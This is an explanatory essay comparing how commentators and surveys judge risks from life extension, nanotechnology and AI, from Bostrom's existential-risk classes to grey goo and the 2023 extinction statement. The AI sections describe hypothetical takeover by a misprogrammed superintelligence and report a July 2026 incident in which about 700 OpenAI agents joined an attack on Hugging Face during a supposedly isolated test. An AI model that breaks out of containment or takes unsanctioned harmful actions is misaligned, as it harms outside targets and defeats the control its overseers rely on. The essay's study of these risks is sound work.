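# How people judge the dangers of life extension, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

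## The technologies, the feared harms and what it means to judge a risk

From the 1980s onwards, one small circle of writers promoted life extension, molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) together as ways of lifting the limits on human life. Members of that circle also wrote many of the early warnings about them. People now mostly discuss much longer lives in terms of crowding, pensions and fairness, tend to regard runaway nanomachines as science fiction, and argue about AI as a possible threat to human survival. The early writers ordered the dangers differently. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways in which humanity might suddenly die out. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and did not include life extension.

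The circle shared a belief in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, but the movement took shape later, largely in California. Self-described transhumanists began to meet formally in Los Angeles in the early 1980s. Eric Drexler made the case for nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992, ran a mailing list that introduced many people to these ideas. Bostrom, who wrote the best-known overview of the technologies' dangers, was also a leading advocate of them. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to persuade scientists and policymakers to take the subject seriously.

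### Three technologies and the harms people fear from them

Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people live well beyond today's maximum of roughly 120 years. Nobody can do this yet. The most familiar worry is overpopulation. If the number of births per year stays constant, a population eventually settles at births per year multiplied by average lifespan, so doubling lifespans doubles the population. This would take decades, and falling birth rates would cancel some or all of the effect. A second worry is inequality. If the treatment is expensive, the rich would gain extra decades to accumulate more wealth, while the poor would live no longer than they do now.

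The fear about life extension that comes closest to catastrophe is that rulers would never die. The economist Bryan Caplan described it in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by specialists. He argued that totalitarian regimes softened or fell mainly because the leader changed. After Stalin died, Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets. Caplan did not think economic failure caused these changes, since both regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. He thought the regimes lacked a way to ensure that each new leader was as committed as the last. Life extension would remove the need for a new leader, and Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in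 peak condition.

A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion of the same fear, replied that ageless dictators would last only about four more years on average, because dictators usually lose power for reasons other than death. This figure is second-hand, and even if it is right, an average over all dictators doesn't answer Caplan, whose examples all ruled until they died.

"Nanotechnology" refers to two quite different things, and a survey question that doesn't separate them is hard to interpret. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of programmable machines to build objects atom by atom, and it does not exist in that form. Nanomaterials, which do exist, are engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre for coatings, cosmetics and many other uses. The main fear about them is that such small particles may be toxic when people breathe them in or absorb them. This fear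 resembles concerns about asbestos or diesel soot. Assessing it requires toxicologists, and people can hold it without believing in self-copying robots.

Molecular nanotechnology raises fears on a much larger scale. Bostrom described robots the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter, copy themselves and could destroy the living world by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sun. He expected such a machine to be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and hard to police because its makers would need neither rare isotopes nor a large factory. When the release is an accident, the scenario is called grey goo. Bostrom worried less about an accident than about a deliberate attack, because careful engineers can prevent accidents in several ways, such as avoiding self-replication altogether or making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in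 nature.

Even without replicators, there would be weapons. Bostrom took up an argument that two rivals with this technology would each have an overwhelming incentive to keep arming and, in a crisis, to strike first. He took these dangers seriously enough to argue that, in the extreme case, other countries should use force against a state that refused to regulate the machines.

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including superintelligence, which is far beyond the human level. People fear both misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use a capable system for bad ends such as attacks, fraud or surveillance. In Bostrom's extreme version, a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence and so imposes its own values on the world. Loss of control means that a system causes harm nobody intended. In Bostrom's example, engineers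 ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the people who asked. The designers had mistakenly made a means to an end the system's overriding goal.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one), and treated probability as a further dimension. A stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in intensity, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition includes outcomes in which everybody lives, but the loss must be permanent. Bostrom therefore counted a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable in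 this technical sense, since humanity could eventually recover.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, which need not end humanity. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately kept the definition loose. They counted a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, excluded one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion, and left the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, simplified this to a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. Other researchers set different thresholds, and a respondent's probability estimate should change with the threshold used. Under any of these definitions, existential risks are the worst subset of global catastrophic risks.

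In 2002, Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes by how things go wrong. His classification relies on the idea of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater mental and physical abilities and far longer lives.

| Class | Outcome | Nanotechnology | Superintelligence | Life extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Sudden extinction, by accident or by design | Deliberate misuse (1st of 11 entries); grey goo accident (6th) | Badly programmed superintelligence (4th) | Not listed |
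| Crunches | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow form | Not listed | Flawed superintelligence takes over, or a small group picks its goals | Appears only as something whose absence might be a disaster |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Not listed | Machine minds help to drive the decline, through rapid evolution | Not listed |

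The ranks in the first row are Bostrom's rough guesses at likelihood, which he offered as a basis for discussion. His overall estimate was equally subjective, and openly so. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later revised the classification.

The last column differs from the others in that life extension never appears as a danger, partly because of how the terms are defined. Much longer lives are part of what Bostrom meant by posthumanity, so they belong to the potential that an existential disaster would destroy. He also considered whether a long delay could itself be an existential disaster. If a good future ought to include the people who are alive now, it would be, because almost all of them would die during the delay, and the 150,000 deaths a day that he cited would be part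 of a disaster already under way. He declined to settle whether a good future ought to include them. Six years later, the introduction to the 2008 book still had "Ageing?" on its chart of risks. Somebody who never shared the transhumanist goal has no reason to count any of this as a loss, and may well see life extension itself as the danger.

Life extension can still be linked to catastrophic risk indirectly, through tyranny. Bostrom listed a repressive world government among the shrieks, and Caplan's undying dictator is one way it could arise. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists totalitarianism, advanced nanotechnology and general AI among the gravest risks of the century, but not life extension. In an extract on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that if totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature, totalitarianism probably isn't a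 global catastrophic risk.

### Four things a respondent may be reporting

When an interviewer asks how dangerous a technology is, the answer measures perceived risk, which is how dangerous people say something is, as distinct from how dangerous it is. But the respondent may have any of four things in mind. Probability is how likely the harm is. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and corresponds to Bostrom's scope and intensity taken together. Worry is how much the prospect troubles the person. Issue priority is how high the person ranks the problem among those they want somebody to deal with.

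The same person can easily rate a risk high on one measure and low on another. Imagine a nurse called Marta who puts the chance that AI escapes human control and kills everyone this century at 10%. With a world population of eight billion, that amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. She gives the outcome the worst possible rating, but she hardly ever thinks about it, so she rates her worry at 2 out of 10. When the interviewer hands her a list of ten problems for the government, she ranks AI eighth, well below hospital waiting times. A newspaper could accurately report that Marta fears for humanity or that she has more pressing concerns, depending on which answers it used.

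She is not necessarily being inconsistent, because she may think that no minister could do anything useful about AI but that more money would shorten waiting times. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can change its probability. Priority depends on what people believe will work, but the other three measures don't have to.

Caplan is a real example of the same pattern. He judged that a lasting world tyranny would be very bad. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5% chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. But he thought life was too short to worry about it, so a survey that asked only about worry would record him as unconcerned.

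The probability people assign to a danger depends on what they know at the time. When physicists built the first atomic bomb, some feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counted it as a real risk at the time, in the subjective sense, because nobody could then be sure. A person who assigns some probability to a disaster from a technology that does not exist yet is likewise reporting a state of knowledge. People can use craters and orbits to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike, but for superintelligence or self-copying nanomachines they have to rely on analogy and argument, which leaves much more room for sensible people to differ.

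### Unreal dangers and ordinary ones

Some people dismiss a danger as unreal, usually by calling it "science fiction". Others think it is real but dismiss it as mundane, an ordinary problem that societies will manage or muddle through.

People who dismiss a danger as science fiction are judging its probability, not its severity. The chance of harm from a future technology is the chance that the technology arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then does the harm. Someone who thinks self-copying nanomachines will never work sets the first factor near zero, so the second hardly matters. The same person can still agree that grey goo would be the end of everything if it happened.

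People who worry about AI also use this dismissal. Bostrom ranked superintelligence among the most likely causes of extinction, but he gave an extremely small probability to a conventional war between humans and a population of roughly human-level robots, a scenario he called common in the mass media. He also suspected that fiction distorts judgement more generally. Because people encounter ideas about the future mostly in films and novels, they may overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories and underestimate that of others, such as a sudden extinction with no heroes. He offered this "good-story bias" as a supposition, without data. It is just as easy to imagine people discounting a danger because they have seen it in a film.

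The mundane dismissal lowers the estimated severity of a danger without changing its probability. In Bostrom's terms, it classes the danger as endurable. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, in a passage that Econlib quoted with some horror, called life extension "a perfect example of something that is a negative externality". Economists use that term for a cost that falls on other people, such as smoke from a factory. Fukuyama meant this as a serious objection to life extension, but the term groups the harm with things that governments tax and regulate, not with the end of the world. Supporters of longer lives often treat the harm as endurable too when they reply. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on the longevity site Lifespan.io, asks whether anyone would withhold the cure for a disease that kills everybody to make sure that one dictator dies of it. That reply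 can succeed even if the dictator would live on, because it weighs that harm against the benefit to everyone else.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes may grow out of several interacting social and natural processes, many of which would not look like even a global catastrophic risk on their own. This argument is about what could happen, and it gives no particular reason to think that longer lives would be one of those processes. It does mean that calling a problem "ordinary" is a judgement about where it leads as well as what it looks like now.

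People who dismiss a danger because they doubt the technology will work respond to different evidence from those who expect society to adapt to it. A nanomachine that copied itself in a laboratory would make someone who had called the idea science fiction reconsider, but a working anti-ageing drug would not have that effect on someone who already expected one and assumed that pension ages would rise to match. A survey that offers only "not concerned" records the same answer for both people.

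Wording can also change people's answers. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same thing differently because it is presented differently. Researchers test for this by randomly dividing people into groups and giving each group a different description of the same thing. One group might read about a treatment that prevents the diseases of old age and so lets people live to 150, and the other about a treatment that lets people live to 150 by preventing the diseases of old age. If the second group is more hostile, the difference in emphasis is the cause, because both groups learned the same facts. If the second description also mentioned overcrowding, the experimenter could not attribute the whole difference to framing, because the second group would have been given an extra consideration.

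## How commentators have argued about each danger

### Nanotechnology: from grey goo to toxic particles

Drexler gave grey goo only two paragraphs and a note in *Engines of Creation*. An earlier chapter explains how fast self-copying machines would multiply. If a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds and each copy does the same, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, to about 68 billion. Within a day they would weigh a ton, and within two they would outweigh the Earth, if the raw materials lasted. In that example the materials run out, because the first machine is floating in a bottle of chemicals. In the grey goo passage, the machines are no longer confined to a bottle. Drexler describes artificial "bacteria" that blow about like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days.

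Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a much wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce organisms or machines that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Like Bostrom two years later, he worried that a small group could do harm that had once required a state, because knowledge alone might be enough. He also distrusted defences. Drexler had proposed a protective swarm of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw only one option left, which he called relinquishment, an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons.

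Several prominent critics objected more to Joy's remedy, relinquishment, than to his account of the danger. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignorance of earlier thinking about future technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were coming anyway and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who debated Joy at Davos in January 2001 and later described the exchange in The New York Review of Books, agreed that the dangers were real but opposed censoring research in advance. He pointed out that biologists had halted gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s, agreed on safety rules and then carried on for 25 years without serious harm.

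Dyson told this story while reviewing *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a swarm of evolving nanorobots that escapes from a company laboratory. Crichton meant the book as a warning, and in a preface that The New Atlantis quoted, he predicted that human recklessness would collide with growing technological power sometime this century. The physics was poor, because air drags harder on smaller things. Dyson calculated that a robot small enough to swim through a capillary could fly at a tenth of an inch per second at most, too slow to chase a person. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology complained in Nanotechnology Now that the swarm could not have reproduced inside its human victims, since people contain no gallium or arsenic for its electronics. Dyson thought the novel's warning held despite such errors, but he applied it to biological knowledge and did not think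 nanorobots mattered much.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made a more damaging attack. He argued that Drexler's assembler, a machine that would build things atom by atom, could not exist. The "fingers" that moved the atoms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Rudy Baum (2003) presented their exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He also wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children," a line Ed Regis quoted in a *Wired* article on Drexler. Regis counted the exchange as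 one of two recent defeats for Drexler, along with the removal of a proposed study of molecular manufacturing from an American bill that funded nanotechnology.

In Britain, comments by the Prince of Wales in 2003 produced headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), an activist group, suspected the science minister of hoping that eminent scientists would declare nanotechnology safe. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop for the inquiry thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some experts there were more concerned about nanotubes and other tiny particles, which might harm people in unpredictable ways.

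The final report kept that emphasis. It described self-replicating machines as too far in the future to concern regulators, and the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) page stressed an immediate need for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to control exposure. Campaigners who had called for a moratorium because of possible damage to human cells could claim support from this, and Corporate Watch said the report had vindicated them. The prince's concern had also changed. A member of the inquiry's working group wrote in Physics World that the new media fuss in 2004 was about his comparison of nanotechnology with thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. In about a year, the feared harm had changed from robots consuming the world to effects that toxicologists could test.

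In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) also dismissed grey goo, the scenario of runaway self-replicating machines, as an "obsolete distraction". He had described this worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be too taken with the benefits of nanotechnology to think about the risks. He still thought that had been responsible, but he wished he had picked a less catchy name. He also wished he had described molecular manufacturing sooner as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, which readers would not imagine swarming. He and Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that factories without self-replicating parts would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He wrote that the real danger was what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition.

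Scientists' refutations may not explain why grey goo faded, because they contradicted each other. Smalley said the machines were impossible, while Drexler said that physical law allowed them but nobody needed to build them. Drexler's argument deals with accidents and hardly applies to deliberate attack, which worried Bostrom more. The astronomer Martin Rees also disagreed with Smalley, writing that grey goo broke no known physical law, according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*. And Smalley had first published his objections in 2001, before *Prey* and the British headlines.

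Slow progress deserves more weight, as Joy's own record shows. He read Drexler's book in the 1980s and spoke about the ethical issues at a conference in 1989. Then physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. His alarm returned in 1999, when a physicist he trusted told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he predicted that the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within 20 years. Dyson observed in 2003 that nothing remotely resembling an assembler had yet emerged, and that was still true when Joy's 20 years ran out.

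Drexler himself blamed redefinition. He complained that "nanotechnology" had come to cover a wide range of almost unrelated research, and that researchers who didn't want their fields associated with grey goo had wrongly denied that his original idea could work. If he was right, we would expect people who kept the original meaning to go on worrying, and some did. Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a report on a 2008 conference in Oxford, listed molecular manufacturing and self-improving AI as the two existential risks on the programme, and said that speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not claim that those were existential risks. Phoenix and his colleague Michael Treder spoke there about weapons, mass unemployment and world dictatorship.

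Slow progress is probably the main reason the fear of grey goo has not returned, because a working assembler would have refuted Smalley's argument and forced everyone back to the old meaning of "nanotechnology". The word's redefinition better explains why toxic particles replaced grey goo as a concern. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* page describes Drexler's more recent research as focused on AI risk.

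### Life extension: crowding, inequality and rulers who never die

The best-known critics of life extension came from outside the field. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, and Francis Fukuyama was a member. In his 2001 essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, Kass argued that people take life seriously because it is short. He doubted that living longer would make anyone happier, and asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more games. He also thought that people determined to stay young would lose interest in having children and in making way for them.

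The council's 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, turned this last point into a social argument. If people stayed at their peak for many more decades, they would have no obvious reason to give up their positions, and the young would wait much longer for responsibility. Fukuyama had made a similar case in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. He thought a society's views change largely because one generation replaces another. He also feared that medicine would lengthen life without preserving health, leaving rich countries with huge numbers of dependent old people.

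Some evidence supports the claim about turnover. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields and outsiders published more. This suggests that a dominant figure can keep newcomers out, at least in one profession. The study is weaker evidence about a world of long lives, where people might change careers several times and universities might abolish permanent posts.

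Fukuyama also discussed undying autocrats in his book. He pointed out that Franco's Spain, Kim Il Sung's North Korea and Castro's Cuba had no way to replace their leaders, so political change had to wait for them to die, and longer lives could extend that wait by decades. Caplan took the idea much further, to a permanent world tyranny. The argument became topical in September 2025, when a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking, through interpreters, about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. Both men had already made longer rule possible by arranging changes to their countries' presidential term limits, and medicine would lengthen it further.

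Fukuyama used his harshest language in 2004, when *Foreign Policy* asked a group of writers to name the world's most dangerous idea and he chose transhumanism. The danger he described was to equality rather than to human survival. He argued that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a common nature, and that people might stop believing this if some could buy themselves a better nature.

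Joy came closer to linking the two subjects when he warned against pursuing near immortality without considering the increased risk of extinction. But he was referring to Kurzweil's plan for people to merge with robots, and the risk came from the robots, so a drug that slowed ageing would not have increased it.

Supporters of life extension usually answer that critics overlook the deaths that aging causes. In Bostrom's 2005 story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a dragon eats thousands of people every day. Nobody can stop it, so people learn to call it natural, and wise men explain that it gives life meaning. When engineers work out how to kill it, these consolations delay them, and many more people die as a result. The story is a good reply to Kass, who found value in mortality itself. It is a weaker reply to Fukuyama, because it doesn't address his concern that longer lives would let people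 hold on to positions of power for much longer.

Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist who campaigns for treatments to repair the damage of ageing, answered the social objections more directly. He argued that a future society with the treatments could choose between having fewer children and refusing to use them, while a society without them would have no choice. In his view, people who hold back the research today because they fear crowding are making that choice for their descendants, a great many of whom will die as a result. His argument is strong if a society can choose collectively, but weaker if each family and each ageing official chooses separately, which is the kind of case Fukuyama described as a "negative externality".

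In a 2010 paper, the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova tested the crowding objection by projecting Sweden's population over 100 years. They found that if ageing stopped altogether at 60, the population would grow by only 22%, from 9.1 million to 11 million. Sweden's low birth rate kept the growth down, and the population of a country with a high birth rate would grow much faster.

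Scientists have also argued that the treatments won't work. In 2005, a group of 28 researchers on ageing dismissed de Grey's programme as far too implausible to deserve respect within their field. They were disputing the promised benefit, but their objection also makes the social harms less likely. Kass, Fukuyama and their opponents saw no need to wait for proof that the treatments would work before discussing those harms. They mostly took longer lives for granted and argued about whether people should want them.

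### AI: from a conference oddity to a warning by the industry

Joy's essay already raised most of today's fears about AI. He expected machines powerful enough to support human-level intelligence by about 2030 and feared that a robot species would replace people. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humanity to the South American marsupials that died out when stronger competitors arrived from the north.

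At the Oxford conference in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that AI could be dangerous even if robots never reproduced. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, it could do a year's human thinking in 31 seconds. If it could also rewrite its own program, it would get better at improving itself, and its intelligence might rise explosively. Yudkowsky added that the set of possible minds is vast and that most of them would not care about people. Humanity would get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Reason's correspondent reported the argument fairly, then joked about gunmen hunting AI researchers and wondered whether he should reconsider covering the institute's conferences.

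The idea became more respectable after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Like Joy's physicists, he was mainly saying that the technology was a long way off, which is reassuring only while it remains true.

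In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Surveys have since tracked the public's reaction.

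The statement was brief and gave no mechanism, probability or policy, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. As evidence, it showed only who was willing to hold the view publicly, but that was still a large change. Some of AI's most celebrated scientists had joined in raising the alarm, whereas one of nanotechnology's most celebrated scientists had led the attack on the alarm about that field.

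By September 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Both men briefed the UN Security Council later that month, according to the Associated Press. However, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

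Warnings from people who sell the technology are hard to interpret. They may be sincere, but they also advertise how powerful the product is, and any rules that follow may keep out smaller companies that can't afford to comply. A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. NDTV reported in the same month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. His resignation is good evidence that he believed this, but not that he was right.

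### The case against the AI alarm

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued this in their reply to the 2023 pause letter. They pointed to exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected to talk of what powerful "digital minds" might do, because it hides the people and companies who decide what to build. An editorial in *Nature* that June likewise urged people to stop discussing a future doomsday when AI posed risks now.

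Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Some measures do address both present harms and future dangers. An independent audit can check for racial bias and for dangerous capabilities, and a liability law need not specify which harm it is meant to deter. But legislators have limited time, and a law written to stop rogue superintelligence might not help a worker dismissed by a faulty algorithm. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms.

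*The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and traces them back to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres group those who promise utopia with those who warn of extinction, because both treat an all-purpose superintelligence as what matters most. They also argue that developers cannot properly test a system whose purpose is undefined, and so should build well-scoped systems for particular tasks.

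The historical link is real. Yudkowsky came out of the same circle as Bostrom and More, and several of the companies' founders took its ideas seriously. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears through work on neural networks, and people can object to human extinction without being transhumanists. The engineering argument doesn't depend on this history, and on the engineering, Gebru and Torres are closer to the people they criticise than either side usually admits. Like Gebru and Torres, campaigners who signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence wanted companies to stop trying to build it, at least until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support.

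Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, they objected that the field had based its central definition on what they called a techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a version of utilitarianism that counts total happiness, and the view that the far future matters most. On Bostrom's definition, a decent society that permanently declined to develop certain technologies could count as an existential catastrophe. Most people would disagree, and Cremer and Kemp thought that a small and unrepresentative group should not decide this for everyone. They did not deny that humanity could die out, and they wanted more research on the possibility, but they proposed studying extinction separately from the loss of a hoped-for future. Their criticism applies directly to Bostrom's treatment of life extension,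 but much less to the 2023 statement, which was only about extinction.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly left motives aside and compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguished progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, which is slower, and from adopting the products, which is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to face the same delays, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

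They used this to attack scenarios like Bostrom's giant calculator. They argued that a system that took its instructions so literally would fail at small tasks first, and that no sensible organisation would then give it control over important ones. They preferred monitoring, limited access and fail-safes to trying to perfect a system's goals. They still expected AI to bring accidents, misuse, inequality and lost jobs, and they feared that restricting it to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

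The weak point in this argument is its assumption that organisations will act sensibly. Competition can push companies to hand over control to a system before it has been shown to be reliable. Adoption also need not be slow inside the companies that build AI, since they can use each new system at once to help develop the next. Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during what was supposed to be an isolated test. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can call this a security failure that better monitoring is meant to prevent, while someone more alarmed can answer that one of the world's leading laboratories had failed to contain its own system.

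The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They still disagreed, mainly about how likely that was. Much of the dispute over whether AI threatens human survival is therefore about speed, as the dispute over nanotechnology partly was.

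### The arguments compared

| Argument | Nanotechnology | Life extension | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises the danger:** it grows without further human decisions | Drexler and Joy on self-copying machines | Little used | Yudkowsky on self-improving systems |
| **Raises the danger:** society could not undo the harm | Joy on a single laboratory accident | Caplan on a permanent tyranny | Yudkowsky on having only one attempt |
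| **Lowers the danger:** the technology won't work, or not soon | Smalley | Researchers who rejected de Grey's programme | Ng; in part, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| **Lowers the danger:** nobody needs the dangerous version | Drexler and Phoenix on desktop factories | Little used | Gebru and Torres on systems for particular tasks |
| **Lowers the danger:** society can adapt | Kurzweil on guidelines and oversight | De Grey on smaller families | Narayanan and Kapoor on monitoring and slow adoption |
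| **Lowers the danger:** the alarm is a distraction | Drexler, who feared weapons more | Little used | Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who stress present harms |

The "distraction" arguments in the last row differ. Drexler wanted people to worry about something that might be just as destructive, whereas Gebru and her co-authors wanted them to turn from a hypothetical catastrophe to harms that had already happened. Both were arguing about which issues should take priority, so neither needed to show that the feared event was impossible.

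The first row best explains why commentators put life extension in a different class. In both the grey goo and runaway AI scenarios, a process feeds itself once started and leaves people with nothing to decide. Longer lives don't multiply in that way, and each feared harm depends on people continuing to make choices, such as how many children to have, when to retire and whether to obey an old ruler. Commentators who want to calm fears about nanotechnology and AI often argue that people would still have choices. Drexler described a desktop machine instead of a swarm, and Narayanan and Kapoor put managers, regulators and customers between an AI system and the power to do harm. Caplan's catastrophic scenario for life extension, by contrast, requires a ruler who has taken the choices away from everyone else.

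## What specialists and forecasters estimate

Few of these commentators put numbers on the dangers they argued about, and the numbers they did give, such as Bostrom's 25% for an existential disaster, were individual guesses. Since 2008, researchers have collected probabilities from larger groups. These groups now rate AI as far more dangerous than nanotechnology, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the question is worded. The main surveys do not ask about life extension.

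### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, people at the Oxford conference where Yudkowsky and Phoenix spoke filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. For each kind of disaster, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median (middle) answers.

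| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
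| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as the most likely causes of extinction, each five times as likely as nuclear war. They thought nanotechnology weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. The AI estimates barely fall as the death toll rises, which suggests that respondents saw few outcomes in which AI kills a billion people but not everybody. They apparently thought that nanotechnology weapons, like other weapons, could do limited damage. They rated extinction from nanotechnology accidents, including grey goo, only a tenth as likely as extinction from nanotechnology weapons. This fits what Bostrom and Drexler had both written by then, that deliberate use was the greater danger.

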